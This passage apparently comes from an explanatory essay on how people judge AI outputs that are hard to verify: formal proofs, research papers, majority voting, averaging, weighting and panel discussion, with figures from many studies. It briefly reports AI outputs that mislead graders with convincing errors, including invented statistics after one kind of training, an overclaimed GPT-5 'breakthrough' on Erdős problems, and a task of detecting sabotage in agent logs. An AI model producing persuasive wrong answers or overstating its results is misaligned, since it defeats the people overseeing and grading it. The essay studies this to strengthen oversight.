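Specialists are also few and can read only so much. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of the manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

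If the proof checker Lean accepts a proof, nobody has to check the argument line by line for a wrong sign. But Lean only shows that the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions as they are written in the code. A person still has to confirm that the code expresses the claim in the paper. For example, someone could write a valid proof that prices.sort() correctly orders any list of single-digit prices, but it wouldn't show that the function works for a shop with higher prices.

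In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof did not match the written paper (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, 2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a different solution from the one in the paper, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem may well be correct, but a reader who assumed that the Lean proof verified the paper would have been mistaken.

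A proof checker such as Lean also cannot establish that a result is new. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems from a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Checking those proofs in Lean would not have revealed the error in the announcement.

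### Research that has to be judged

Code, calculations and formal proofs can be checked with tests that give the same result whoever runs them. Research usually has no such test, so someone has to judge whether the question was worth asking, whether the experiment could answer it, and how much the results support the conclusion.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, sought the people best able to judge AI agents' research. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, they gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The agents could not look up the original findings because they were not yet online. The researchers who wrote the papers, and had spent months on the same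 questions, then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

The reviewers rejected both of the AI agents' papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done the engineering without human help and supplied code to reproduce every result, so the checkable part of the work was in good order. The reviewers objected to the reasoning. One agent had tried a few ways of detecting a change in a model's data from the model's internal workings, found that none of them worked, and concluded that no such method existed. Rerunning its experiments would have confirmed that those methods failed, but would not have revealed that the conclusion didn't follow.

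Ordinary expert reviewers may be much less reliable on such questions. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of the papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. Reviewers usually have a few hours per paper, may come from a neighbouring field, and are not expected to verify every line.

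The original authors had more time and knowledge, but they weren't neutral. They knew an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own way of answering the questions. The sample was also only two papers, partly because grading at this depth takes experts days. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the papers were unambiguously poor, and they published the reviews so that others could judge. AI reviewers that the agents consulted had raised many of the same objections. That support is limited, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed just as perceptive.

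The authors also found the agents' writing dense, heavily hedged and hard to follow. These papers lacked the fluency and confidence that mislead lay graders, so the study can't show whether experts would have caught the same faults in papers that had both. Researchers could test this by planting a known flaw in a fluent, confident paper and counting how many experts notice it.

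## Combining independent judgements by averaging or voting

Single graders make mistakes, so developers often ask several people to grade the same output separately and then combine the grades. *How the Wisdom of Crowds Could Fight Facebook’s Fact-Checking Problem* (Allen and Rand, 2021) describes a classic example of this method, in which the statistician Francis Galton examined guesses of an ox's weight from a county fair contest. Individual guesses varied widely, but their average was only one pound off because the high and low errors cancelled out. The method fails when most people err in the same direction.

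### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet worked out when a majority is more likely to be right than one of its members. His theorem applies to questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021) give a modern version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*. It assumes that every voter has the same probability p of being right, that p is more than one half, and that the voters' errors are independent. For an odd number of voters n,

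P(majority is right) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where k is the number of voters who are right and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. Under these assumptions the probability rises with n and approaches 1.

Suppose five graders each pass or fail an answer, and each is right 60% of the time. The probability that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.346. For exactly four it is 0.259 and for all five 0.078. The majority is therefore right about 68% of the time.

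Extra voters help because they correct a wrong majority more often than they overturn a right one. The majority of three of these graders is right 64.8% of the time. Adding two more corrects a wrong majority if exactly one of the three was right and both new graders are right, which happens 10.4% of the time. It overturns a right majority if exactly two of the three were right and both new graders are wrong, which happens 6.9% of the time. The difference, about 3.5 points, is the gain in accuracy from using five graders instead of three.

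If each grader is right only 40% of the time, adding graders makes the majority less accurate, and a majority of five is right about 32% of the time. Lay graders are also wrong more often than right when an answer contains a convincing error. In the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, one kind of model training cut the share of wrong answers that graders caught from 59% to 35%. If all the wrong answers had been equally convincing and the graders' errors independent, a majority of five would have caught 67% of them before the training and 23% afterwards.

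### Why average accuracy can mislead

Developers rarely know how accurate graders are on a particular answer. At best they know the average over many answers. Suppose lay graders are right 70% of the time on four answers in five, but only 20% of the time on the rest, which contain convincing errors. Their average accuracy is 60%, as in the first example, but large panels perform very differently:

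| Number of graders | Right 60% of the time on every answer | Right 40% of the time on every answer | Right 70% of the time on most answers, 20% on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 68% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% | 79% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 80% |

In the mixed case, the majority's accuracy can't rise above 80%. A single grader catches 20% of the convincing errors, a majority of five catches about 6%, and a majority of 101 catches practically none. A developer who trains a model on the votes of a large panel would therefore reward nearly every convincing error, even though the panel is more accurate overall than a single grader.

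Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a fundamental tension between independence and competence. People who vote in secret can't influence one another, but they still share evidence, concepts and surroundings, which make them right or wrong together. A theorist can restore independence by considering only cases in which all the shared influences are the same. But in some of those cases the evidence is misleading, and most voters are more likely to be wrong than right. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that we can reasonably expect larger groups to do better in suitable conditions, but not huge groups to be infallible.

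The most important influence that graders share is the output itself. If it contains an invented statistic, everyone who grades it sees the same misleading evidence. The same problem arises when people vote after hearing the same debate between AI systems.

### How reliable is an average?

Many grades are scores, which developers average instead of counting votes. The Spearman–Brown formula, which the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, predicts the reliability of the average of k graders' scores from the intraclass correlation (ICC) of a single grader:

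reliability of the average = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

If the ICC is 0.27, differences between outputs account for 27% of the variance in scores, and differences between graders and random error account for the other 73%. Averaging the scores of ten independent graders divides the 73 by ten and leaves the 27 unchanged, so the reliability of the average is 27 / (27 + 7.3), or about 0.79. With five graders it is about 0.65.

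The figure of 0.27 comes from lay graders in Chi and colleagues' study of emotional support, who judged how far a response comforted the user. When they judged whether it sided with the user's account, their ICC was only 0.08. If 0.08 is the figure for a single grader, averaging ten graders would give a reliability of about 0.47, and it would take 43 graders to match the 0.79 that ten reach on comfort. The study had only about three lay graders per response, which implies a reliability of about 0.53 for comfort and 0.21 for siding with the user. This supports the suspicion that three people were too few to show what lay people in general can detect.

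The formula assumes that additional graders are as good as the original ones. A developer who has already hired all the careful workers available will gain less than the formula predicts from adding careless ones.

A reliable average can still be wrong, because reliability only means that another panel of similar people would reproduce it. If lay people consistently give higher scores to answers with citations, whether or not the citations support the claims, averaging preserves that preference because the graders share it. Suppose the average score from an unlimited lay crowd would have a correlation of 0.5 with the true quality of the answers. A single grader with an ICC of 0.27 would then have a correlation of about 0.26 with true quality, and the average of ten would reach 0.44. Adding more lay graders could never raise it above 0.5, so beyond ten or so the developer would do better to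 look for a different kind of grader.

### How many votes a panel is really worth

When graders make the same mistakes, a panel contains less information than its size suggests. Statisticians estimate how much less with the effective number of votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If graders' errors have an average correlation of r, the average of n graders is about as noisy as the average of a smaller number of independent graders. That number falls from n when r is 0 to one when r is 1. Even a small correlation matters in a large panel. With r at 0.1, nine graders are equivalent to five independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to about nine. However many graders the developer adds, the panel can't be equivalent to more than 1/r independent graders, which is ten in this case.

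Both r and the ICC describe how closely graders' judgements vary together, so they are easy to confuse. A high ICC makes an average more reliable, since graders who give similar scores are responding to the same features of the outputs, whereas a high r means that graders are wrong about the same outputs.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured r for AI models rather than people. Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded 1,000 items from RewardBench, a test with an answer key in which the grader picks the better of two responses. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.44, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or about two, independent graders. The panel's majority vote was right 92.7% of the time. In Kohli's simulation, independent graders with the same individual error rates reached 99.5%. The best single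 model reached 95.5%, although a developer would need the answer key to know which model that was.

Kohli found similar results on three tests of language understanding, which used the majority label of 100 people as the correct answer. On one test, all nine models were right on 290 of the 1,000 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been right on about 29 items and all nine wrong on fewer than one. Even when all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Most of the shortfall was not due to some items being harder than others, at least when Kohli measured difficulty by how much the 100 people disagreed.

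Choosing models from different developers lowered the correlation only slightly, from about 0.44 for pairs from the same developer to 0.39. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering slightly increased the overlap.

People seem to do better. Kohli estimates that ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the test, which implies an error correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.17. But the design favours people, because Kohli drew the ten labels at random from the 100 collected for each item and compared them with the majority of the same 100. If most people make the same mistake, it becomes the reference answer and no longer counts as an error. The estimate therefore doesn't measure how a human panel would do on items that most people get wrong, which is the case that matters most for technical content.

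### Lay panels compared with experts

Researchers have studied pooled lay judgements since well before chatbots. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks, to label language data that experts had already labelled. In one task, ten workers scored each of 100 news headlines for anger, fear, joy and other emotions. The researchers asked how many workers' scores they had to average to agree with a group of experts as closely as another expert did.

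On average, it took four workers to match one expert, but the number varied a lot by emotion. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, while joy took seven and surprise took nine. For fear, even ten fell just short. The 7,000 scores cost two dollars in total. In another task, workers chose which meaning of "president" a text used, and their majority differed from the reference label in only one of 177 cases. In that case, nine of the ten workers had voted against the reference label, which wrongly classed the president of Egypt as the head of a company.

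These results came from tasks that needed little expertise, such as judging whether a headline is sad, which any fluent reader can do. They still helped to make crowdwork look like a cheap substitute for expertise. Machine-written summaries take more care to check, and *SummEval* found almost no correlation between crowdworkers' and experts' scores for them, even though five crowdworkers had graded each summary. Snow and colleagues also compared an average of several workers with a single expert, although a panel of experts would have benefited from averaging too.

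Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, tried a harder task, using 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had selected for fact-checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 Americans each rated the accuracy of 20 articles after reading only the headline and the first sentence or so. The researchers averaged the lay ratings within groups that had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

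The three fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another at 0.62 on average, and all three chose the same category, such as "true" or "misleading", for only about half the articles. Eight lay people who knew the publisher's name reached a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which was not significantly lower than 0.62. It took twelve lay people to do as well when they didn't know the publisher's name. A group of 22 who knew it reached 0.66. Ten ratings cost about 90 cents per article.

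However, this comparison is biased in the crowd's favour. The 0.62 is the correlation between one fact-checker and another, whereas the crowd was compared with the average of three fact-checkers, which is less noisy. A fourth fact-checker whose ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with those of each of the three would have a correlation of about 0.72 with their average. Even the 22 lay people fell short of that, but they came surprisingly close, given that each spent about half a minute per article and did no research.

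The crowd was also better at the clearer cases. Allen and colleagues checked how often a crowd of 26 lay people would rate a randomly chosen true article above one that was not true. The crowd did so at least 90% of the time when the fact-checkers had been unanimous, and 74% to 78% of the time when they had disagreed.

This may only partly carry over to AI outputs. False news stories often have implausible headlines, which help lay readers spot them, but a language model can state a wrong dose in the same sober tone as a right one. Lay panels would probably be good at spotting outlandish claims about current events in a chatbot's answer, but much worse at checking its chemistry.

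*Investigating “Who” in the Crowdsourcing of News Credibility* compared how two lay groups (journalism and media students, and freelance workers) rated the credibility of 50 articles about climate science with how journalists and climate scientists rated them. Ten to fifteen raters were enough for the results to converge, but both lay groups agreed more with the journalists than with the scientists. They may have judged the articles by features that journalists also look for, such as sourcing and balance, while the scientists looked at the science. If so, adding more raters would only have produced a more precise version of the journalists' view.

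Specialised subjects cause similar trouble. In *Idea Evaluation for Solutions to Specialized Problems* (Gimpel, Laubacher and colleagues, 2025), lay crowds evaluated 104 proposals from online contests about climate change. The more specialised the contest, the less closely the crowd's ratings matched those of an expert jury. The paper reports that changing the evaluation procedure can counteract this. It distinguishes rating each idea separately from ranking ideas against one another, and ranking may be easier for someone who doesn't know what a good proposal looks like. The jury's ratings are only a substitute for knowing how well the proposals work, since it can take decades to find out.

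### Mean, median or majority

Suppose five graders score a medical answer 4, 4, 4, 5 and 1 out of 5. The mean is 3.6 and the median, the middle score, is 4. If the pass mark is 3, the answer passes by four votes to one.

The mean uses every score in full, so it is usually the best choice when errors are moderate and fall on both sides of the right score, but a single careless or hostile grader can shift it. The median is safer when some graders click at random or want to manipulate the result, because an extreme score moves it no more than a slightly high or low one. A majority vote suits yes-or-no questions, such as whether a program runs, but it discards how good or bad each grader thought the output was.

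Voting can also produce inconsistent results when there are several options or criteria. If three graders rank outputs A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so there is no overall winner. A similar problem can arise with a rubric that requires an answer to be correct, complete and safe. If one grader thinks an answer is only incorrect, another only incomplete and the third only unsafe, each criterion passes by two votes to one, although all three graders think the answer should fail.

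Voting on each criterion makes sense if the objections are likely to be separate mistakes, since the majority can outvote each one. Voting on the whole answer is more cautious when passing a bad answer would be dangerous.

### Weighting by track record or confidence

A developer who knows how accurate each grader has been can give some votes more weight. If errors are independent and a grader is equally accurate on both kinds of answer, the best weight is

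weight = log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

A grader who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their vote counts for the other side. Suppose an expert who is right 90% of the time joins four lay graders who are each right 60% of the time. With natural logarithms, the expert's weight is 2.20 and each lay grader's is 0.41. The four lay graders together can't outvote the expert, so the weighted panel is right 90% of the time. With equal votes, the majority would be right only 79% of the time, which is worse than using the expert alone.

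Snow and colleagues used a more detailed version of this rule. They estimated from expert-labelled examples how often each worker gave each answer when it was right and when it was wrong. This raised accuracy over a simple majority vote by an average of 4.0 percentage points when workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, and by 3.4 points when they put events in order. Some workers had been careless, so discounting their answers improved the results.

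Weighting helps less when graders are similar or make the same mistakes. Kohli weighted the nine AI models by accuracy and gained at most 0.2 points over a simple majority. Allen and colleagues found that using only people with above-average political knowledge did not significantly improve a crowd of 26, but it roughly halved the number needed to match the fact-checkers' agreement with one another. Choosing better graders therefore mainly saves money on a large panel, but it can also make a small panel noticeably more accurate.

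A track record is useful only if the test questions resemble the real ones. Lay graders who catch obvious errors will earn high weights and keep them when the errors are more convincing. Developers should therefore include some convincing errors among the test questions, which means paying experts to find or write them.

Weighting by confidence is easier, because graders can state how sure they are, but it works only if the surer graders are more often right. Kahneman and Klein's warning about experts' confidence applies here, and a convincing error is likely to make lay graders wrong but confident. A developer can check whether surer graders are more accurate by comparing confidence with accuracy on questions with known answers.

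These weights don't make sense for questions of preference, because a grader who prefers blunt answers has no error rate to estimate. Dietrich and Spiekermann limit jury theorems to decisions that can be correct or incorrect.

Even on factual questions, combining separate grades can obscure the most useful one. In the medical example, the grader who gave a 1 may have misread the scale, or may be a pharmacist who noticed that the dose was ten times too high. Taking the median or a majority vote discards her score, and taking the mean dilutes it. A developer can send any answer with one very low score to another grader, but that grader may miss the error too. The other four might have changed their scores if she had told them about the dose, but independent graders don't share their reasons.

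## What discussion adds to a panel's judgement

In a deliberating panel, a pharmacist who notices that a dose is ten times too high can tell the other graders before they decide. Discussion can bring together facts that different members know, expose a mistake in someone's reasoning, or show that two graders have read the question differently. But it can also lead graders to copy one another, overlook what only one of them knows, or settle on a more extreme view than any of them held at first. Most evidence on when each effect occurs comes from tasks other than grading AI outputs.

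### When one correct grader is enough

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin spent decades comparing groups with individuals. He found that a group usually adopts a correct answer if a member who has it can demonstrate that it is correct. The others must accept the same rules and understand enough to recognise a correct solution, and the member who has it must be able and willing to explain it in the time available. One correct member often convinces the whole group on a mathematical problem, but usually needs another member's support on a question of general knowledge, where proof is harder.

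A programmer could demonstrate the sorting error in the shop owner's code in seconds by running the function on 5, 30 and 8, but a counsellor who finds a chatbot's reply subtly patronising has no similar test to show that it is.

The table shows how much discussion could matter for five graders who make independent errors. It compares a majority vote with discussions in which correct members always persuade the rest.

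| How the panel decides | Each grader is right 60% of the time | Each grader is right 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 68% | 6% |
| Discussion, if two correct members can persuade the rest | 91% | 26% |
| Discussion, if one correct member can persuade the rest | 99% | 67% |

The last column represents convincing errors, which a larger voting panel would catch even less often. A discussing panel is much more likely to catch them if one grader can demonstrate the error. But these figures are upper limits, because a convincing error also gives the graders who miss it arguments for approving the answer. One grader in Wen and colleagues' experiment cited invented statistics as a reason to approve a wrong answer, and could have used them to persuade others in a discussion.

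### Facts that only one member knows

Suppose three doctors compare two chatbot answers, A and B. All three notice that A is clearer and follows the current guideline. Each also notices one fault in A that the other two miss. If every point counts equally, each doctor sees two points for A and one against, so all three vote for A. But together they know of three faults and only two advantages, so B is the better answer. Counting or averaging their separate verdicts would not reveal this.

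Psychologists call it a hidden profile when the facts that show which option is best are divided among a group's members, so that no one sees them all. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of students to choose between candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, most groups chose the best candidate. When each member saw only some of that candidate's strengths, most groups chose someone else, although together they had the same facts.

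One reason is that more people can mention a fact that everyone knows. If each doctor has a 50% chance of mentioning any point they know, a point that all three know comes up 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of the time, and a point that only one knows comes up 50% of the time. On average, the doctors would hear 1.75 of A's two advantages but only 1.5 of its three faults. They may also hold back a fault after saying they prefer A. A simple precaution is to have every grader list the faults they found before anyone states a preference.

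### Copying and polarisation

Graders who have talked to one another tend to make the same errors, so averaging their grades cancels out fewer of them. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* points out that people who repeatedly share and update their opinions can herd towards a wrong answer. If five graders give identical scores because they all deferred to the most confident one, the developer has only one independent opinion despite paying for five.

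Discussion also often moves a group further from the middle than its average member was beforehand, an effect psychologists call group polarisation. If most graders already think an answer is slightly unsafe, most of the arguments they exchange will be about its dangers, and they may all want to avoid looking careless. A panel whose scores for safety averaged 2.4 out of 5 before discussion could end up agreeing on 1. Mock juries have similarly settled on higher damages than their members first favoured. Such a shift is sometimes justified, as when a panel learns that an answer contains a tenfold overdose and lowers its score to 1.

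### Small groups in a large crowd

Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, tested whether a crowd can gain from discussion without losing the benefits of independence. They asked 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires eight questions with numerical answers, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and gave them 20 seconds to write down each answer. Groups of five then had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four of the questions. Finally, everyone answered all eight again on their own.

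Among the 280 groups with complete answers, the average of four groups' agreed answers had 49.2% less error than the average of all 1,400 members' first answers. A second attempt alone doesn't explain this improvement, because on questions the groups had not discussed, the error of the averaged answers fell by less than 3% between people's first and second attempts.

Agreed answers were also less biased than the average of the same group's first answers, so discussion reduced a kind of error that averaging does not remove. Navajas and colleagues tested seven simple rules that groups could have followed instead, such as taking the median or trusting the most confident member, and all of them gave less accurate answers than discussion did. When they repeated the experiment with 100 students, the students said they had mostly shared arguments and reasoned together.

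However, the benefit depended on having several groups. One group's agreed answer was not significantly more accurate than the average of its five members' first answers, and two groups' agreed answers, averaged together, were not significantly more accurate than the average of ten people's first answers. Discussion brought the members of each group closer together but moved the groups further apart, so averaging across groups cancelled some of their errors, a benefit that a developer who hires a single panel doesn't get. The average of people's second answers had 26% less error when they came from different groups than when they had talked to one another.

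The tiny p-values overstate how secure the result is, because the researchers calculated many of them by repeatedly resampling answers to the same four questions. They also used the mean to represent the large crowd, and wild guesses can distort a mean. They discarded the most extreme guesses, but the crowd's median might still have done better. Most people can make a rough guess at general-knowledge questions like these, whereas a lay panel may know nothing about the chemistry in a chatbot's answer.

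### Specialists who discussed eye photographs

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, studied a task closer to expert grading. Doctors grade photographs of the retina on a five-level scale for diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. Three retina specialists graded 1,958 photographs separately, then used a form of adjudication, discussing the photographs on which they differed until they all agreed.

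Before discussion, the individual specialists detected 74.4% to 82.1% of the cases that the panel later agreed were moderate or worse disease. A majority vote of their first grades would have detected 88.1%, so the panel identified the remaining 11.9% only through discussion. False alarms were already rare before discussion.

Many of the disagreements were about things one specialist could point out to another. Specks of dust on the lens looked like microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels that are an early sign of the disease, but the specks recurred across many images. Some specialists had also used a different rule for a related condition, macular oedema, counting deposits up to twice as far from the centre of the retina as the standard protocol allowed. When the discussion exposed this, they reassessed the affected images. The specialists also agreed on more precise boundaries between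 the levels of disease. All three said afterwards that they had been more precise than doctors usually are in everyday practice.

A discussion like this might have shown the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study that their rubric had no suitable score for some answers.

The retinal figures don't show how often the agreed grades were right, because those grades were the reference. If all three specialists missed the same lesion, they had no disagreement to discuss, and the miss counted as a correct grade.

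Some indirect evidence suggests that discussion improved the grades. Krause and colleagues gave their AI classifier sharper images and scored it against the grades that specialists had agreed on through discussion. Its score for detecting mild or worse disease rose from 0.952 to 0.984, where 1 is perfect. It barely improved when scored against the specialists' majority vote. Sharper images should make tiny lesions easier to see, so this suggests that the agreed grades recorded those lesions more accurately. But the researchers had tuned the classifier on other images that specialists had graded by discussion, which may have favoured the agreed grades.

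Panels can hold their discussions remotely. Ali, Basham and colleagues (2019), in *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, compared in-person panels with panels that reviewed images remotely and at different times. The two kinds of panel agreed closely in their grades, with kappas between 0.92 and 0.96. Panels that used a rubric listing the features of the disease needed fewer rounds to agree.

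### Disagreements that crowdworkers could and couldn't settle

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, recruited 316 crowdworkers. Some judged whether product reviews were sarcastic, while others used written definitions to judge whether a sentence showed that a person had lived or died in a particular place. After labelling the texts alone, workers joined groups of three in which one member disagreed with the other two. They discussed each case in writing under pseudonyms, then voted privately for one of the two labels or for "irresolvable". A case counted as resolved only if every active member chose the same label.

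Groups were less likely to resolve a case if their members blamed the disagreement on a vague definition, contradictory evidence in the text, or personal taste. Clear rules helped in the place task, where one worker wrote, "We were able to refer to the definition of LivedIn." But sarcasm cases were not significantly harder to resolve than the others overall, so the reason for a disagreement seems to have mattered more than the task. Workers gave these reasons after the discussion, though, so a group that had failed to agree may have called the case a matter of taste to explain its failure.

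Discussion also made workers' answers more accurate on the 25 place sentences that had official answers. Asking workers to reconsider didn't improve accuracy, and neither did showing them how the others had voted, so the improvement seems to have come from exchanging reasons rather than from the pressure of being outnumbered. However, the two groups without discussion had only 24 and 26 workers, and the analysis excluded "irresolvable" votes, which may have removed some of the hardest cases.

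When a group did agree, it was less likely to be right if its members thought the case needed more expertise. Lay graders can't pool knowledge that none of them has. Groups were more likely to agree, and to be right, when one member wrote much more than another. Schaekermann and colleagues found this surprising, but it would make sense if the member who wrote more was often the one who could explain the correct answer.

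*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) paired crowdworkers who disagreed and let them argue by chat. On 23 difficult questions about where people had lived, discussion raised workers' average accuracy by 16.7 percentage points. The gain was only 6.8 points for workers who instead read an argument for the opposite answer and could then change their own. Unlike an argument written in advance, a chat partner can respond to a worker's particular mistake.

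Chen and colleagues also used word puzzles with about seven to ten possible answers. In a shorter practice puzzle, workers had to choose which of "business", "card" and "knot" was related to "suit" or "tie" but not to "corporation" or "speed". The answer is "card", and someone who chose "knot" can see the mistake once their partner mentions that a ship's speed is measured in knots. Discussion raised average accuracy on the puzzles from 66.7% to 98.8%.

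These were nearly ideal conditions for discussion. The researchers had designed each puzzle to have one best answer and checked it with expert testers. They also trained the workers to recognise good arguments. Only 12 people did the puzzles, and they could discuss the same puzzle with several partners, so one good argument could spread. Even so, it is striking how rarely workers went on believing a wrong answer once someone could show them why it was wrong.

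On the place questions, each chat took an average of 225 seconds of worker time, compared with 14 seconds for reading an argument and reconsidering, so it makes sense to use discussion only for cases where it is likely to help. *Judgment Sieve (2023)* tested a way of choosing between more context and discussion, depending on whether people found a case ambiguous or disagreed about it. In the most uncertain tenth of cases, disagreement fell by 22.2% when people rated how similar two words were, but by only 11.2% when they rated how toxic a comment was. That fits the idea that people's values limit what discussion can resolve, although two tasks aren't enough to establish it.

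### Agreement within a panel and between panels

Graders who agree after a discussion may have found the right answer, or they may just have settled on the same one. A developer can learn more by giving the same outputs to several panels that have no contact with each other. If the panels reach different conclusions, agreement within each panel is much weaker evidence that its conclusion is right.

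For *Your comments are meaner than your score*, researchers did this with experienced reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. The reviewers formed four panels, and each panel discussed and scored the same pool of grant applications. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, give the levels of agreement, measured by alpha:

| Whose scores the researchers compared | Alpha |
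|---|---|
| Individual reviewers | 0.08 |
| Reviewers on the same panel, after discussion | 0.67 |
| Different panels | −0.05 |

Two panels would have scored the same applications very differently, but someone who observed only one of them would have thought its scores fairly reliable.

Part of the explanation may be what the researchers call score calibration talk, in which reviewers discuss the scores themselves, for example by telling a colleague that her comments sound harsher than her score. Panels that spent more time on this converged more, though four panels are too few to establish a pattern. Such talk can teach reviewers to use the scale in the same way without helping them recognise better research.

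The low agreement between panels is partly due to the applications used, which had all eventually won funding and so may have differed little in quality. If some panels were stricter than others, that would also lower alpha. The study therefore leaves open whether panels can tell excellent applications from bad ones, but it does show that reviewers can agree much more after a discussion without their panel agreeing any better with other panels.

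At real NIH meetings, the reviewers assigned to an application, usually three, announce their scores before the whole panel votes. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2019) write in *Laughter and the Chair* that the other members anchor their scores to the announced ones. The final score averages everyone's vote, but it may contain little more information than the assigned reviewers' judgements.

The retinal panels agreed closely with one another, probably because their members could point to the same lesion and apply the same definition to it. Reviewers have no comparable way to show that a project is important. Many judgements of AI outputs can't be shown to be right in this way either, such as whether a reply is warm enough or a research idea is promising.

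The Buenos Aires groups' answers also moved further apart as the members of each group converged, yet discussion improved the crowd's accuracy. Navajas and colleagues could average the answers of many groups, whereas a grant application normally goes before one panel. A developer hiring 15 graders would probably do better with three panels of five than with one panel of 15. If the three panels often disagree, the developer also learns not to rely much on any one of them.

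### Discussion of AI outputs

In a 2026 evaluation of AI answers to health questions in Rwanda, clinicians whose ratings of an answer differed by more than one point discussed them with a supervisor. The evaluation cost about $9.17 per query, far less than the $86 that OpenAI estimated for an expert's first comparison in GDPval, though a GDPval task involves much more material to check.

Limiting discussion to large gaps saves money, but it has two weaknesses. First, it excludes one-point differences that can decide whether an answer passes, such as ratings of 2 and 3 when the pass mark is 3. Second, clinicians who overlook the same error won't discuss it, because their ratings agree. A developer could address the second weakness by also sending a random sample of answers with matching ratings to discussion. If the clinicians change many of those ratings, agreement doesn't reliably show that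 an answer needs no further attention.

A supervisor who asks each clinician for evidence may bring out a fact that only one of them noticed. If the supervisor announces a rating first, the clinicians may simply agree, especially those whose jobs depend on the supervisor.

In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) adapted the Buenos Aires procedure so that groups of three small language models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, could deliberate. The groups estimated the number of discs in a jar, reviewed 100 papers submitted to an AI conference, looked for sabotage in records of AI agents' work, and forecast football results. The study's findings are evidence about models and don't show how discussion affects people's judgement.

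In all four tasks, the models' agreed answers were more accurate than the average of their first answers. Two of the tasks were also given to groups of three copies of the same model. Discussion did not improve those groups' answers, probably because the copies had little new information to exchange. In three of the four tasks, one model's own answers were more accurate than the mixed group's, but it was not always the same model, so a developer could not have known in advance which one to rely on.

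In every task except the football forecasts, each model also gave a private answer after the discussion, so that it could differ from the group if it still had doubts. The models rarely did so in the sabotage task, where 417 of 447 private answers were identical to the group's agreed answer.

### How to run a discussion

In most of these experiments, people graded alone before they talked. This gives every grader a view of their own to defend and lets the developer measure what the discussion changed. Krause and colleagues needed the specialists' first grades to show that a majority vote would have missed 11.9% of the more serious cases. Grading first also identifies disagreements, so the panel doesn't have to discuss everything. But people may become attached to their first answer, which is a reason to collect it privately and let them change it without embarrassment.

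Requiring a panel to agree can make its members work harder. Schaekermann and colleagues cite research on jurors in which a unanimity rule led to more conflict, more changes of mind and greater confidence in the verdict. That confidence is a benefit only if the verdict is right, and a dissenter may give in just to end the meeting.

A private final vote avoids some of that pressure. In Buenos Aires, averaging people's private second answers gave somewhat more accurate results than averaging the groups' agreed answers, though this depended on the question. Private votes also record disagreements that discussion couldn't resolve. If a panel splits three to two on whether a chatbot should be blunt about a patient's chances, the developer should know about the split. When the panel is judging whether a dose is correct, the developer needs a single answer, but a remaining dissenter is a good reason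 to check that answer again.

None of these experiments compared panels with and without a chair. The Buenos Aires groups had a moderator who only wrote down their answer. In the Delphi method, which organisations use for forecasting and policy, experts give anonymous estimates with reasons, a facilitator summarises them, and the experts revise their estimates over several rounds without meeting. Anonymity makes it harder to defer to a senior colleague. But a facilitator who leaves out a point that seems irrelevant may remove a fact that only one expert knew, so the original comments should remain available.

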